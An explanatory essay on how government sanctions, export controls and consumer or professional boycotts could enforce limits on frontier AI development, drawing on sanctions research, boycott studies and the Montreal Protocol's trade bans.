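# Sanctions and commercial boycotts as tools to enforce limits on AI development

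## What sanctions and boycotts are, and which limits on AI they could enforce

Sanctions and boycotts are ways of changing what someone does by refusing to deal with them. Governments impose sanctions by restricting trade, finance or technology to change or constrain another party's conduct. In a boycott, consumers, businesses or members of a profession together refuse to deal with a target until it meets a demand. Governments have long used sanctions in response to invasions and nuclear weapons programmes, and consumers have boycotted companies over issues such as labour conditions and racial segregation.

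The use of sanctions and boycotts in AI is recent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers since 2022, and some draft treaties on AI contain sanctions clauses. Such pressure might enforce a limit on AI development, meaning a rule or demand that caps, slows, conditions or forbids the building or release of some AI systems. Most such limits are still proposals, and anyone who proposes one has to explain what happens to a developer who ignores it. Sanctions and boycotts are one possible answer, but they are a good one only if they can sway a company that expects to gain a great deal by carrying on, and if the people applying them will accept the burden of doing so.

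### The instruments

The standard definition of economic sanctions, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions*, is the deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations, ordered by a state or an international body in response to the target's political behaviour. Scholars call the party that orders the sanction the sender. The target can be a state, a company or a person, and a government can sanction its own citizens. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, whose definition is quoted in *International Economic Sanctions*, also count the threat of withdrawal. This matters because a sender does not have to carry out a threat that works.

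Scholars disagree about what counts as "political". Robert Pape calls a US threat against China a sanction if it concerns human rights, but a trade war if it concerns copyright. David Baldwin sees no clear line between the two. His broader usage is more practical for AI, because training a model is a commercial act that governments increasingly treat as a security matter.

The broadest sanction is the trade embargo, which forbids all trade with a target or all trade in one kind of good, such as arms. An export control is narrower and requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain users or places. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need such a licence to receive US technology. A financial sanction freezes assets, or denies the target credit, banking services or access to capital markets. It depends on banks, as *Economic and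 Financial Sanctions in U.S. National Security Strategy* (Jermano, 2018) points out, and private firms often cut ties with a target to protect their reputation and avoid penalties.

In all three cases the government forbids domestic sellers and banks to deal with the target, so some of the cost falls at home from the first day. Moehr (2018), in *Secondary Sanctions*, calls such measures primary sanctions. A secondary sanction threatens to penalise foreign companies that keep dealing with the target. The aim, according to Beaucillon in *‘Secondary Sanctions’*, is to isolate the target from as many of its international business relations as possible, and lawyers dispute whether international law allows this. Few governments can attempt it, because it requires a market or a currency that foreign companies cannot do without, which in practice has mostly meant the United States.

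In a procurement ban, a government stops its agencies, and sometimes its contractors, from buying the target's products. This requires no power outside its borders, and states and cities can do it too.

Private parties have three instruments. In a consumer boycott, customers organise to stop buying or to cancel subscriptions. In a professional boycott, researchers or engineers refuse to work for an institution, collaborate with it or visit it. In divestment, investors, from pension funds to individuals, sell or refuse to hold a company's stock as a protest. Selling existing shares passes them to another owner and takes no money out of the company, so divestment hurts the company mainly through embarrassment, or through a lower share price when it next needs to raise capital.

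### Coercion, denial and fines

The same sanction or boycott can be used for coercion or denial. Coercion is meant to pressure the target into choosing to comply, and the sender lifts the pressure when it does. Denial is meant to deprive the target of the means to act, whatever it chooses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Libya, where governments froze state funds so that Muammar Gaddafi could not pay mercenaries.

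A rule that withholds chips from an AI developer until it admits outside auditors would be coercion, while a rule that withholds them indefinitely, whether or not it admits auditors, would be denial. Coercion fails when the target would rather bear the loss than comply, and denial fails when the target finds another supplier. Denial also gives the target no reason to behave better, since nothing it does will get the rule lifted.

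An ordinary regulatory fine differs from both sanctions and boycotts. A regulator finds that a company has broken an existing law and sets a penalty within known bounds, so firms can budget for it. The company pays and goes on trading. A sanction withdraws a relationship the target depends on, and the loss keeps growing for as long as the sanction lasts. The distinction is not absolute, and Margaret Doxey described sanctions that punish past violations as "a kind of fine". But a regulator can fine only companies within its jurisdiction, while an export control can hurt a company that has never operated there.

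### Where a developer can be squeezed

Jermano suggests that a sender first look for the target's vulnerabilities (its dependencies and chokepoints) and then ask whether it has leverage over them, which it has only if the target relies on the sender or on firms under the sender's jurisdiction. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, relies above all on compute, the processing power used to train and run its models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. It also needs money, people and buyers.

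| What the developer needs | Who controls it | How easily the developer finds a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines (indirectly, through its chip suppliers) | ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines; a few US and Japanese firms dominate other tools | Hardly at all, for years |
| AI chips | Nvidia designs most of them, Google and Amazon design their own, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones | It can change designer at some cost; replacing TSMC is far harder |
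| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers | Fairly easily, unless a government binds all the providers at once |
| Capital | Investors, lenders and the stock market | Easily, while investors expect large profits |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers, who can leave | Easily for most posts, with difficulty for a few senior researchers |
| Business customers | Companies and public agencies | Slowly for a very large contract, quickly for small ones |
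| Consumers | Millions of individual users | Easily, unless very many leave together |

Control is most concentrated at the top of the table. A few companies in a few countries supply the machines and the chips, so a few governments acting together could attempt denial. A developer would still keep the chips it already owns, so denial would affect its next models more than its current ones. Further down the table, control is scattered among people who would have to organise, and they could hope for coercion at most.

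Capital looks like a strong lever because the leading developers need so much of it, but investors mostly push against limits. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Anthropic went public in November. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) described laboratories weighing safety against investor pressure to release models. Still, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning it announced that it would delay its next model. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders punish every delay.

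Staff may have more influence than their numbers suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and that he sees something similar with customers. He has an obvious interest in this story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will name whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about. Even so, a rival that keeps losing good candidates over one practice can fix the problem by adopting it, which is a smaller concession than slowing down.

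### The limits on offer

A cap on training compute would forbid developers to train a model with more than a set amount of processing. A pause would temporarily stop the training of new frontier models. A waiting period would allow training but delay when a new model may help build the next one, to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their more capable successors. Required safeguards would not restrict the pace of development but would make it conditional on tests, security or outside audits. The most sweeping proposal is a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks.

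Sanctions could enforce some of these limits much better than others, because the sender must first detect a breach. Large training runs need large data centres, and governments can count their chips and measure their electricity use. Outsiders cannot see whether a company's researchers used one model to improve the next. A ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce because developers cannot reliably predict how capable a model will be before they train it, so the sender might learn of a breach too late for sanctions to help.

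Existing limits in the United States are much less substantial than any of this. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

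The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The accord sets no penalties or timeline, though it leaves room to turn the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Nvidia's signature is notable because the other signatories need its products, but the accord does not oblige it to withhold chips from a company that skips its audit.

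In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would help detect breaches, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. In the November sequel, he wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

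The sequel contains five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises them:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally
- mandatory testing, by government or licensed third parties, with power to block both releases and internal training
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next
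- capability thresholds that a developer may not cross without matching gains in safety and security

A power to block training is stronger than any fine, because the developer cannot pay its way past it.

Anthropic has adopted a few measures on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over the six generations of models he assumes before a critical level of capability, the waits would total 84 days. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already responded to the first essay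 by questioning whether an industry in an outright race for market share should police itself at all, and by pointing out that Amodei's company was winning that race. His objection applies to any promise enforced only by the company that made it.

### When a target gives in

Hufbauer and his colleagues reduce successful coercion to one comparison: defiance must cost the target more than it thinks compliance would. With uncertainty added, a target complies when

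p × L > G

where L is what the target would lose under the sanction, p is the chance, as the target sees it, that the sender will really impose it, and G is the net gain from defying the limit instead of keeping to it. L need not be money. Baldwin argues that sanctions which barely dent an economy can still work on a target that fears becoming a pariah, and an AI company that competes for recruits has some reason to fear the same.

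The sender has a comparison of its own. It will carry out the threat when

q × V > C

where V is what the limit is worth to the sender, q is the chance that the sanction brings the target back within it, and C is what the sanction costs the sender. A target that can work out this sum will not believe a threat that fails it, however loudly the sender repeats it. (A sender may also punish at a loss in order to be believed next time, which amounts to adding something to the left side.)

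In this example, every number is invented. A government demands that a developer wait 60 days before using each new model to build the next. Skipping the wait would earn the developer an extra $4 billion. The government threatens to respond by ending its purchases from the developer and barring cloud companies from serving it, which would cost the developer $10 billion. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the government would carry out the threat, so its expected loss from skipping the wait is $6 billion. That is more than the $4 billion gain, so it waits. If it had put the chance below 40%, it would have skipped the wait.

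Suppose the limit is worth $8 billion to the government, the sanction would have an even chance of restoring it, and imposing the sanction would cost $2 billion in lost services and lost business for the cloud companies. The expected benefit of $4 billion exceeds the cost, so the threat is worth carrying out.

Suppose the developer also believes that the first company to reach some level of AI will win a prize worth $500 billion, and that skipping the wait raises its chance of being first by three percentage points. That adds $15 billion to the gain from defiance, for a total of $19 billion. A $10 billion sanction would no longer deter the developer, even if it were certain the sanction would come. If it put the chance of a sanction at 60%, as before, the sanction would have to cost it more than about $32 billion.

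The same belief makes the government less willing to impose the sanction. If it fears that holding back its own developer raises by one percentage point the chance that a foreign rival takes the prize, and it counts that outcome as a $500 billion loss, the sanction costs it another $5 billion. That brings the total to $7 billion, more than the expected benefit of $4 billion. The developer can do the same calculation, so p falls towards zero.

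Real developers do seem to reason about time in this way. "A six-week delay is very substantial", Amodei wrote, in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). His company accepted a 14-day wait alone and wants a law to impose a longer one on everyone, which fits the arithmetic. Part of the gain from defiance is protection against rivals who do not wait. A rule that binds all developers removes that part, but they would still be tempted to jump ahead of rivals who do wait. A developer's fear of losing control of its models lowers G, but only as far as its management shares that fear.

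Denying a developer chips can work however much it expects to gain from a large model, because it cannot train one without them. But the more it expects to gain, the more it will spend on finding chips elsewhere.

To apply any of this to a real episode, one has to keep apart two things that, as Jermano complains, the literature on sanctions tends to conflate: the damage a sanction does and whether the sender gets what it wanted. A target can lose a great deal and not move. It can also keep to a limit for reasons that have nothing to do with the pressure. The questions to put to each case are therefore these:

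1. What did the sender demand?
2. What pressure did it apply?
3. What did the pressure do to the target?
4. What did it cost the sender?
5. Did the target keep to the limit?

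## How often sanctions and boycotts have worked in other fields

Published success rates for economic sanctions range from about 4% to 56%. Most of the spread comes from how researchers define a sanction and a success, so a rate is hard to interpret without those definitions. Researchers have counted the results of boycotts less often. They have mostly measured the effect on sales or share prices, which can fall without the company changing its conduct.

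### What counts as a success

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, which they split into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They gave each observation two marks out of four, one for how far the sender achieved the policy result it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an observation as a success if the two marks multiplied to 9 or more. This requires at least a 3 on both scales, meaning that the sender got at least part of what it wanted and that sanctions contributed substantially. Of the 204 observations, 70 (34%) were successes.

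The scores are judgments that rely heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions. Sanctions get credit for results achieved alongside military force, but not for punishing a target or satisfying voters at home, which is sometimes all a government wanted. Hufbauer and colleagues cite the US sanctions on China after the Tiananmen Square massacre. Those sanctions failed as coercion but may have done what President George H. W. Bush needed.

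Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 1990 edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five of the successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases. He argued that direct or indirect force had decided the outcome in 18 of the rejected cases. In eight he found no evidence that the target made the concession, six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were indeterminate. His definition excludes trade disputes. It also excludes economic warfare, which tries to weaken an enemy's military capabilities instead of changing its mind, so most denial could never count as a success.

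Kimberly Elliott, a co-author of the original study, replied in *The Sanctions Glass: Half Full or Completely Empty?* (1998). She objected that Pape was asking whether sanctions achieve major goals on their own, while the study had asked whether they contribute. Pape held to his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The gap between 34% and 4% exaggerates the disagreement, because the 2007 edition of the study also warns that "presidents and publics should not count on sanctions alone". Pape's question is more relevant to anyone who wants to enforce a limit on AI with sanctions alone.

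Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases, including 567 that never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of the cases are trade disputes. The success rate is 27% if success means that the target gave in, partly or fully, and 41% if it also includes negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually concedes something too. Both figures count 388 unfinished or unclear cases as failures. Without those cases, the rates are 38% and 56%.

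The largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base. Its fourth release has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and leaves out threats of sanctions (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). Its coders take outcomes from public documents or the sanctioning party's announcements. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) advises caution with such announcements, because a government's aims may have changed by the time it lifts a long-running sanction. Exel Magazine puts the success rate in the database at 30 to 50 percent.

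Of 455 cases that cite the defence of human rights, about 40% are still running, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% ended in a settlement and 15% failed. The success rate is therefore about 40% of all cases, or about two-thirds of those that have ended.

| Count | Cases and period | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
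| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Target conceded, and force does not explain why | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005, threats included | Target gave in partly or fully | 27% (38% of known outcomes) |
| Morgan and colleagues, loose | The same cases | Target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 41% (56% of known outcomes) |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,547 cases, 1950–2023 | Sender's announcement or public documents report success | 30–50%, as Exel Magazine reports it |

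### Threats that never had to be carried out

A dataset of imposed sanctions omits cases where the threat alone worked, which are some of the best results. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that scholars have underrated economic coercion for this reason.

A target that would rather give in than live under a sanction should give in as soon as it believes the threat, because it then avoids the sanction altogether. A sender that would rather accept the status quo than bear its own losses from a sanction should not threaten one. If both sides knew each other's resolve and could bargain over any fraction of the demand, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose a sanction.

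Governments impose sanctions when they misjudge each other's resolve, cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, or are arguing over something that cannot be divided. In most of these cases, the target has already heard the threat and refused. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore produces a selection effect, because these cases differ systematically from disputes that ended at the threat stage. The 1990 edition of the Hufbauer study included only five such disputes among its 116 cases.

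Secret threats are hard to find, so Drezner studied disputes in which US law requires officials to announce their threats. He combined three existing datasets covering 195 episodes in which the United States wanted other countries to lower trade barriers, respect core labour standards or protect the environment. He counted an episode as a success only if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

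| What the US wanted | Successes where it only threatened | Successes where it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Core labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All three | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference across all 195 episodes is highly statistically significant, though for trade barriers alone it just misses the 10% level. Even some of the imposed sanctions that succeeded fit the theory, since several targets of environmental sanctions gave in within days, once they realised the United States was not bluffing.

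Pape had already objected that trade disputes tell us little about whether sanctions can achieve ambitious political goals. Drezner answers that telling a country to change its domestic laws is a political demand. He adds that higher stakes should make all coercion less successful, without changing the advantage of threats over imposed sanctions. He also cites a few political examples, such as the US threat to withdraw aid from Yugoslavia in 2001, which he credits with the arrest of Slobodan Milošević. His reply seems right for a demand that another country make its AI developers accept outside audits, which would resemble the labour and environmental cases. It seems doubtful for a demand that the country stop training frontier models, because that would be unlike those cases.

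The dataset of Morgan and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. It contains 576 successes on the loose definition, 262 of which came at the threat stage. Senders succeeded in about 46% of the cases that never went beyond a threat, compared with 37% of those in which they imposed sanctions.

Selection can also make sanctions look more effective than they are. Drezner concedes that senders may never issue threats they expect to fail, and those cases would be missing from the data too. The size of the selection effect varies over time. Felbermayr and colleagues find that before the 1970s, large countries were if anything slightly less likely to impose sanctions on much smaller ones, but since the 1990s they have been more likely to. The researchers suspect that threats used to be enough, and that threats work less well now that a small country can trade with so many others.

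### What predicts success

Sanctions have worked most often when the demand was modest. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions with a limited goal, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was about 30% when the sender wanted to change a regime, impair a country's military potential or force some other major change of policy, and 21% when it wanted to stop a minor military adventure. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, sanctions meant to change a specific policy have the highest failure rate of any non-security goal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first finding, because a specific policy can matter enormously to the target. A 60-day wait between AI models and a ban on superintelligence are both specific policies, but the ban would hurt a developer far more.

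Sanctions have worked more often against friendly countries than hostile ones. They succeeded in 46% of cases where relations with the sanctioning country had been cordial, 33% where they had been neutral and 19% where they had been antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it. A friendly country usually has more trade and aid to lose, and it worries less that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. Democracies gave in 47% of the time and autocracies 28%.

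Successful sanctions also cost the target more, averaging 3.3% of its national product compared with 1.6% for failed ones, excluding the extreme case of Iraq. The target's dependence on trade with the sender is a weak predictor of success. The sender accounted for 33% of the target's trade in successful cases and 29% in failures, and the difference is seldom statistically significant after controlling for other factors. A sender can trade heavily with a target and still choose a sanction that does it little economic harm.

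The value of allies is less clear. Morgan and colleagues report that 51% of multilateral sanctions and 31% of unilateral ones succeeded by their strict definition. Hufbauer and colleagues find no difference overall, though in their data cooperation helps when the goal is ambitious. They also warn that a sender may have to weaken its sanctions to win reluctant allies' support.

Researchers can reach different answers about what makes sanctions work depending on which predictors they control for. Some studies find that sanctions work better against allies, some find no difference, and some find that they work worse. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) addressed this by running a regression on every possible combination of 18 predictors from the literature, 262,143 in all. They used an earlier version of the threat dataset, covering 1971 to 2000.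 Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution consistently predicted success at both the threat and the imposition stage. The importance of the other predictors depended on the model.

The sanctions on Russia are an example of sanctions that some large economies did not join. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with countries that did not. Over the same period, Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary trade diversion would explain. The researchers think these gains may have offset Russia's losses entirely.

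Successful sanctions were also shorter, averaging 4.4 years against 8.4 for failures. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that a sender should impose strong sanctions at once, because a target with time will find other suppliers. That is plausible, but the figures cannot prove it, since success itself ends a sanction early.

All these findings concern states, and an AI company differs from a state in ways that could make sanctions either more or less effective. Pape blames the failure of sanctions partly on nationalism, which leads people to endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners. A company has no population to rally, although its government may take its side if the pressure comes from abroad. Pape's other reasons are that states find substitutes for what they have lost and that rulers shift the burden onto people with less power, both of which companies can also do.

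### How often companies give in to boycotts

Nobody has assembled a list of boycotts comparable to the sanctions datasets. The closest equivalent is the sociologist Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), which studied boycotts that major newspapers reported against US companies between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the companies made some concession.

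That rate also has selection problems. Most calls for a boycott never reach a national newspaper, and including them would surely lower the rate. Including companies that quietly change a policy when an activist group first writes to them would raise it.

King found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got more media attention, and when their reputation or sales were already declining. He thinks executives usually concede to stop the bad publicity rather than because they are losing customers, since the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. If he is right, media coverage matters more to a boycott's success than how many shoppers take part, and the best target is a company with a good reputation to protect but some recent trouble. Falling sales would also be a poor test of whether a boycott is working.

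### Lost sales

Lost sales are hard to measure because one has to estimate what the company would have sold without the boycott. Economists disagree, for example, about the American boycott of French wine in 2003, over France's opposition to the invasion of Iraq. In *Consumer Boycotts* (2009), Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie compared weekly supermarket sales of French and other wines in several US cities. They estimated that the boycott reduced sales of French wine by 26% at its peak and by 13% over about six months. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues disputed an earlier version of that paper in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (2007). French wine was already in decline in the United States and sells especially well around the December holidays, so sales would be expected to fall early in the year even without a boycott. Once they allowed for both, they found that the boycott had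 no effect. France did not change its position on the war, and its winemakers had no power to change it.

A boycott can even raise sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells Latin American groceries, praised President Trump at the White House. Calls for a boycott spread on social media, but he refused to apologise, and Trump's supporters urged people to buy Goya instead. Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu tracked the purchases of a large panel of households in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), comparing Goya's sales before and after the episode and between heavily Republican and heavily Democratic counties. Boycott posts dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by 22%, mostly because of new customers in Republican areas. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Regular customers hardly changed what they bought, perhaps because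 they liked the products.

Bud Light did much worse than Goya. In April 2023 it sent a personalised can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservative customers stopped buying the beer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), by the same three researchers, found that sales over the next three months were about 28% below those of the same months in earlier years, and that they had not recovered a year later. Many Bud Light drinkers were conservative, and they could buy a nearly identical beer from the same shelf at about the same price. Goya's core customers did not share the politics of the company's critics and had no such easy substitute. Chatbots are closer to Bud Light than to Goya's products in how easily customers can switch to a substitute.

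The brewer responded by putting two marketing executives on leave and promising to focus its marketing on subjects such as sport and music. This is the clearest concession among consumer boycotts whose effects have been measured. However, the boycotters had no organisation that could accept the concession and tell people to start buying again, and most of them did not.

The largest estimate concerns Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, campaigned for Trump in 2024 and led a drive to cut the federal workforce in early 2025. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham et al., 2025) compares monthly vehicle registrations in counties with more and fewer Democratic voters. It estimates that without Musk's politics Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more vehicles in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, an increase of 67%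 to 83%, and that his politics raised other makers' electric and hybrid sales by 17% to 22%. These figures cover everyone put off by Musk's politics, including people who had never heard of a boycott, so the organised campaign of 2025 accounts for only part of the effect.

Musk left his government post at the end of May 2025. He had told investors in April that he would spend more time on Tesla, but his appointment was also limited to 130 days and about to end. His departure is therefore weak evidence that the boycott influenced him.

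### Lost share value and the case of South Africa

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so they can move differently from sales. Tesla's shares lost about half their value between December 2024 and March 2025. By December 2025 they had reached a new record as investors bet on robots and self-driving cars, although the company had not won back its lost American customers. King found in later work on boycotts that a target's share price fell by close to 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage. A fall of that size may worry an executive, but a share can regain it in an ordinary week.

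The campaign against apartheid South Africa is the strongest test of financial pressure because so many people joined it. From the 1970s onward, universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there, and in the 1980s many companies left the country. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan examined share price movements around the main events, including announcements by pension funds, acts of the US Congress and companies' decisions to withdraw, and compared them with those expected from the wider market's movements. They found no discernible effect on the value of the companies involved and little effect on South Africa's financial markets. They also found weak evidence that institutional investors held more of a company's shares after it withdrew.

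Yet apartheid did end, and many of the companies did leave. Hufbauer and colleagues give the government sanctions against South Africa four out of four for the result and three out of four for their contribution, which multiply to a score of 12. They also point to pressure from lenders and investors that no government ordered. In the mid-1980s these lenders and investors seem to have shunned South Africa because political unrest and the prospect of sanctions made it a bad risk. Unlike divestment, a bank's refusal to renew a loan takes money away from the borrower at once.

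## The Montreal Protocol: a trade ban that enforced limits on a technology

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Its members promised to limit their use of the chemicals and to stop trading in them with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Some draft AI treaties also contain trade clauses, so it matters how much the trade restrictions contributed to this success.

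The most important of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Giving up CFCs looked expensive, because more than $128 billion of installed equipment in the United States relied on them in 1987, according to the OECD's review *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Industry argued that no affordable substitute existed.

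The original treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production and consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Because the treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, a member could not comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead. Governments later agreed to end nearly all use of these CFCs and halons in rich countries by the end of 1995 and in developing countries by 2010.

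### How the trade bans worked

The original text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set out the trade bans in stages, starting with the chemicals themselves. From January 1990 members had to ban imports of the listed CFCs and halons from non-members. From January 1993 developing countries in the treaty could not export them to non-members, and later amendments extended this ban to all members. After 1993 members also could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

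The next stage covered products that contain the chemicals. Governments listed six kinds: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients of plastic foam. The list took effect in May 1992, and members then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-members. Under the ban, a country outside the treaty could sell refrigerators to members only if it made them without CFCs.

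The last planned stage of the trade ban would have covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which then ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. Governments had to decide by 1994 whether this was feasible. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it, and governments dropped the idea. Customs officers could have found traces of CFCs in some goods only at great expense, and in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, they would have found none.

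Members also had to discourage exports to non-members of technology for producing or using CFCs, and to stop offering new subsidies for such exports.

A non-member could avoid the import bans by submitting data showing that it met the treaty's limits. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a small committee of members examined these data. The bans were therefore coercion rather than denial, since a country could end them by complying.

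Members have used the same method for chemicals they added later. A country that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals in it. The current version of UNEP's *Article 4* also contains trade bans for HFCs, which replaced many CFCs and warm the climate but do not harm ozone.

### Why countries believed the threat

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett explains why this threat was more credible than most. When some countries restrict CFCs and others do not, production tends to move to the others, which economists call trade leakage. A refrigerator factory outside the treaty can keep using the cheap chemical and undercut factories inside it. Members then lose business, and the ozone layer gains little, because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released.

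An import ban stops much of this leakage, so members had a selfish reason to impose it even if it never persuaded anyone to join. The cost of imposing sanctions, which usually weakens the threat to use them, was small or even negative. The export ban did lose members' chemical companies some customers, but the treaty was phasing out that business anyway.

The threat also became stronger as more countries joined, because a non-member then lost access to more markets. In an invented example, a country earns $100 million a year in profit from refrigerator exports, split equally among 100 countries, and would have to spend $60 million a year to replace CFCs. If it stays out of the treaty, it loses $1 million a year for each country that joins, so it does better by joining once there are more than 60 members. If someone else pays $40 million of its yearly costs, that threshold falls to 20. Each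 country that joins also brings the remaining countries closer to their own thresholds.

The import ban on chemicals took legal effect in January 1990, when China, India and South Korea had not yet joined the protocol. All three had joined by the time the ban on products was due in 1993, so it had little trade left to stop. The claim in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough, is therefore true only in a loose sense.

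The bans also carried a legal risk. Barrett thinks they plainly conflict with the principle of non-discrimination in world trade law, but no government had challenged them when he wrote in 1999. Any challenger would have been attacking a treaty that most of its trading partners had signed.

### Which countries joined because of trade

South Korea is the best example. Its domestic CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching away from CFCs were much higher than the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade clauses threatened its access to the US and European markets. It joined the protocol in 1992.

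Those electronics mostly contained no CFCs, but their manufacturers used the chemicals as cleaning solvents. The exports were therefore exposed mainly to the threatened ban on goods made with CFCs, which governments abandoned as unworkable the year after South Korea joined. The threat may still have helped to bring in an important producer, because nobody yet knew that members could not carry it out at reasonable cost.

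The trade bans were less decisive for the largest developing countries. The bans had been in the treaty since 1987, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before governments met in London in 1990. According to a report from the treaty's early years by the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a US government research centre, many were waiting for concrete help with the switch. China and India said openly that they would join only if they received enough money. In London the rich countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and donors added $80 million to cover China and India.

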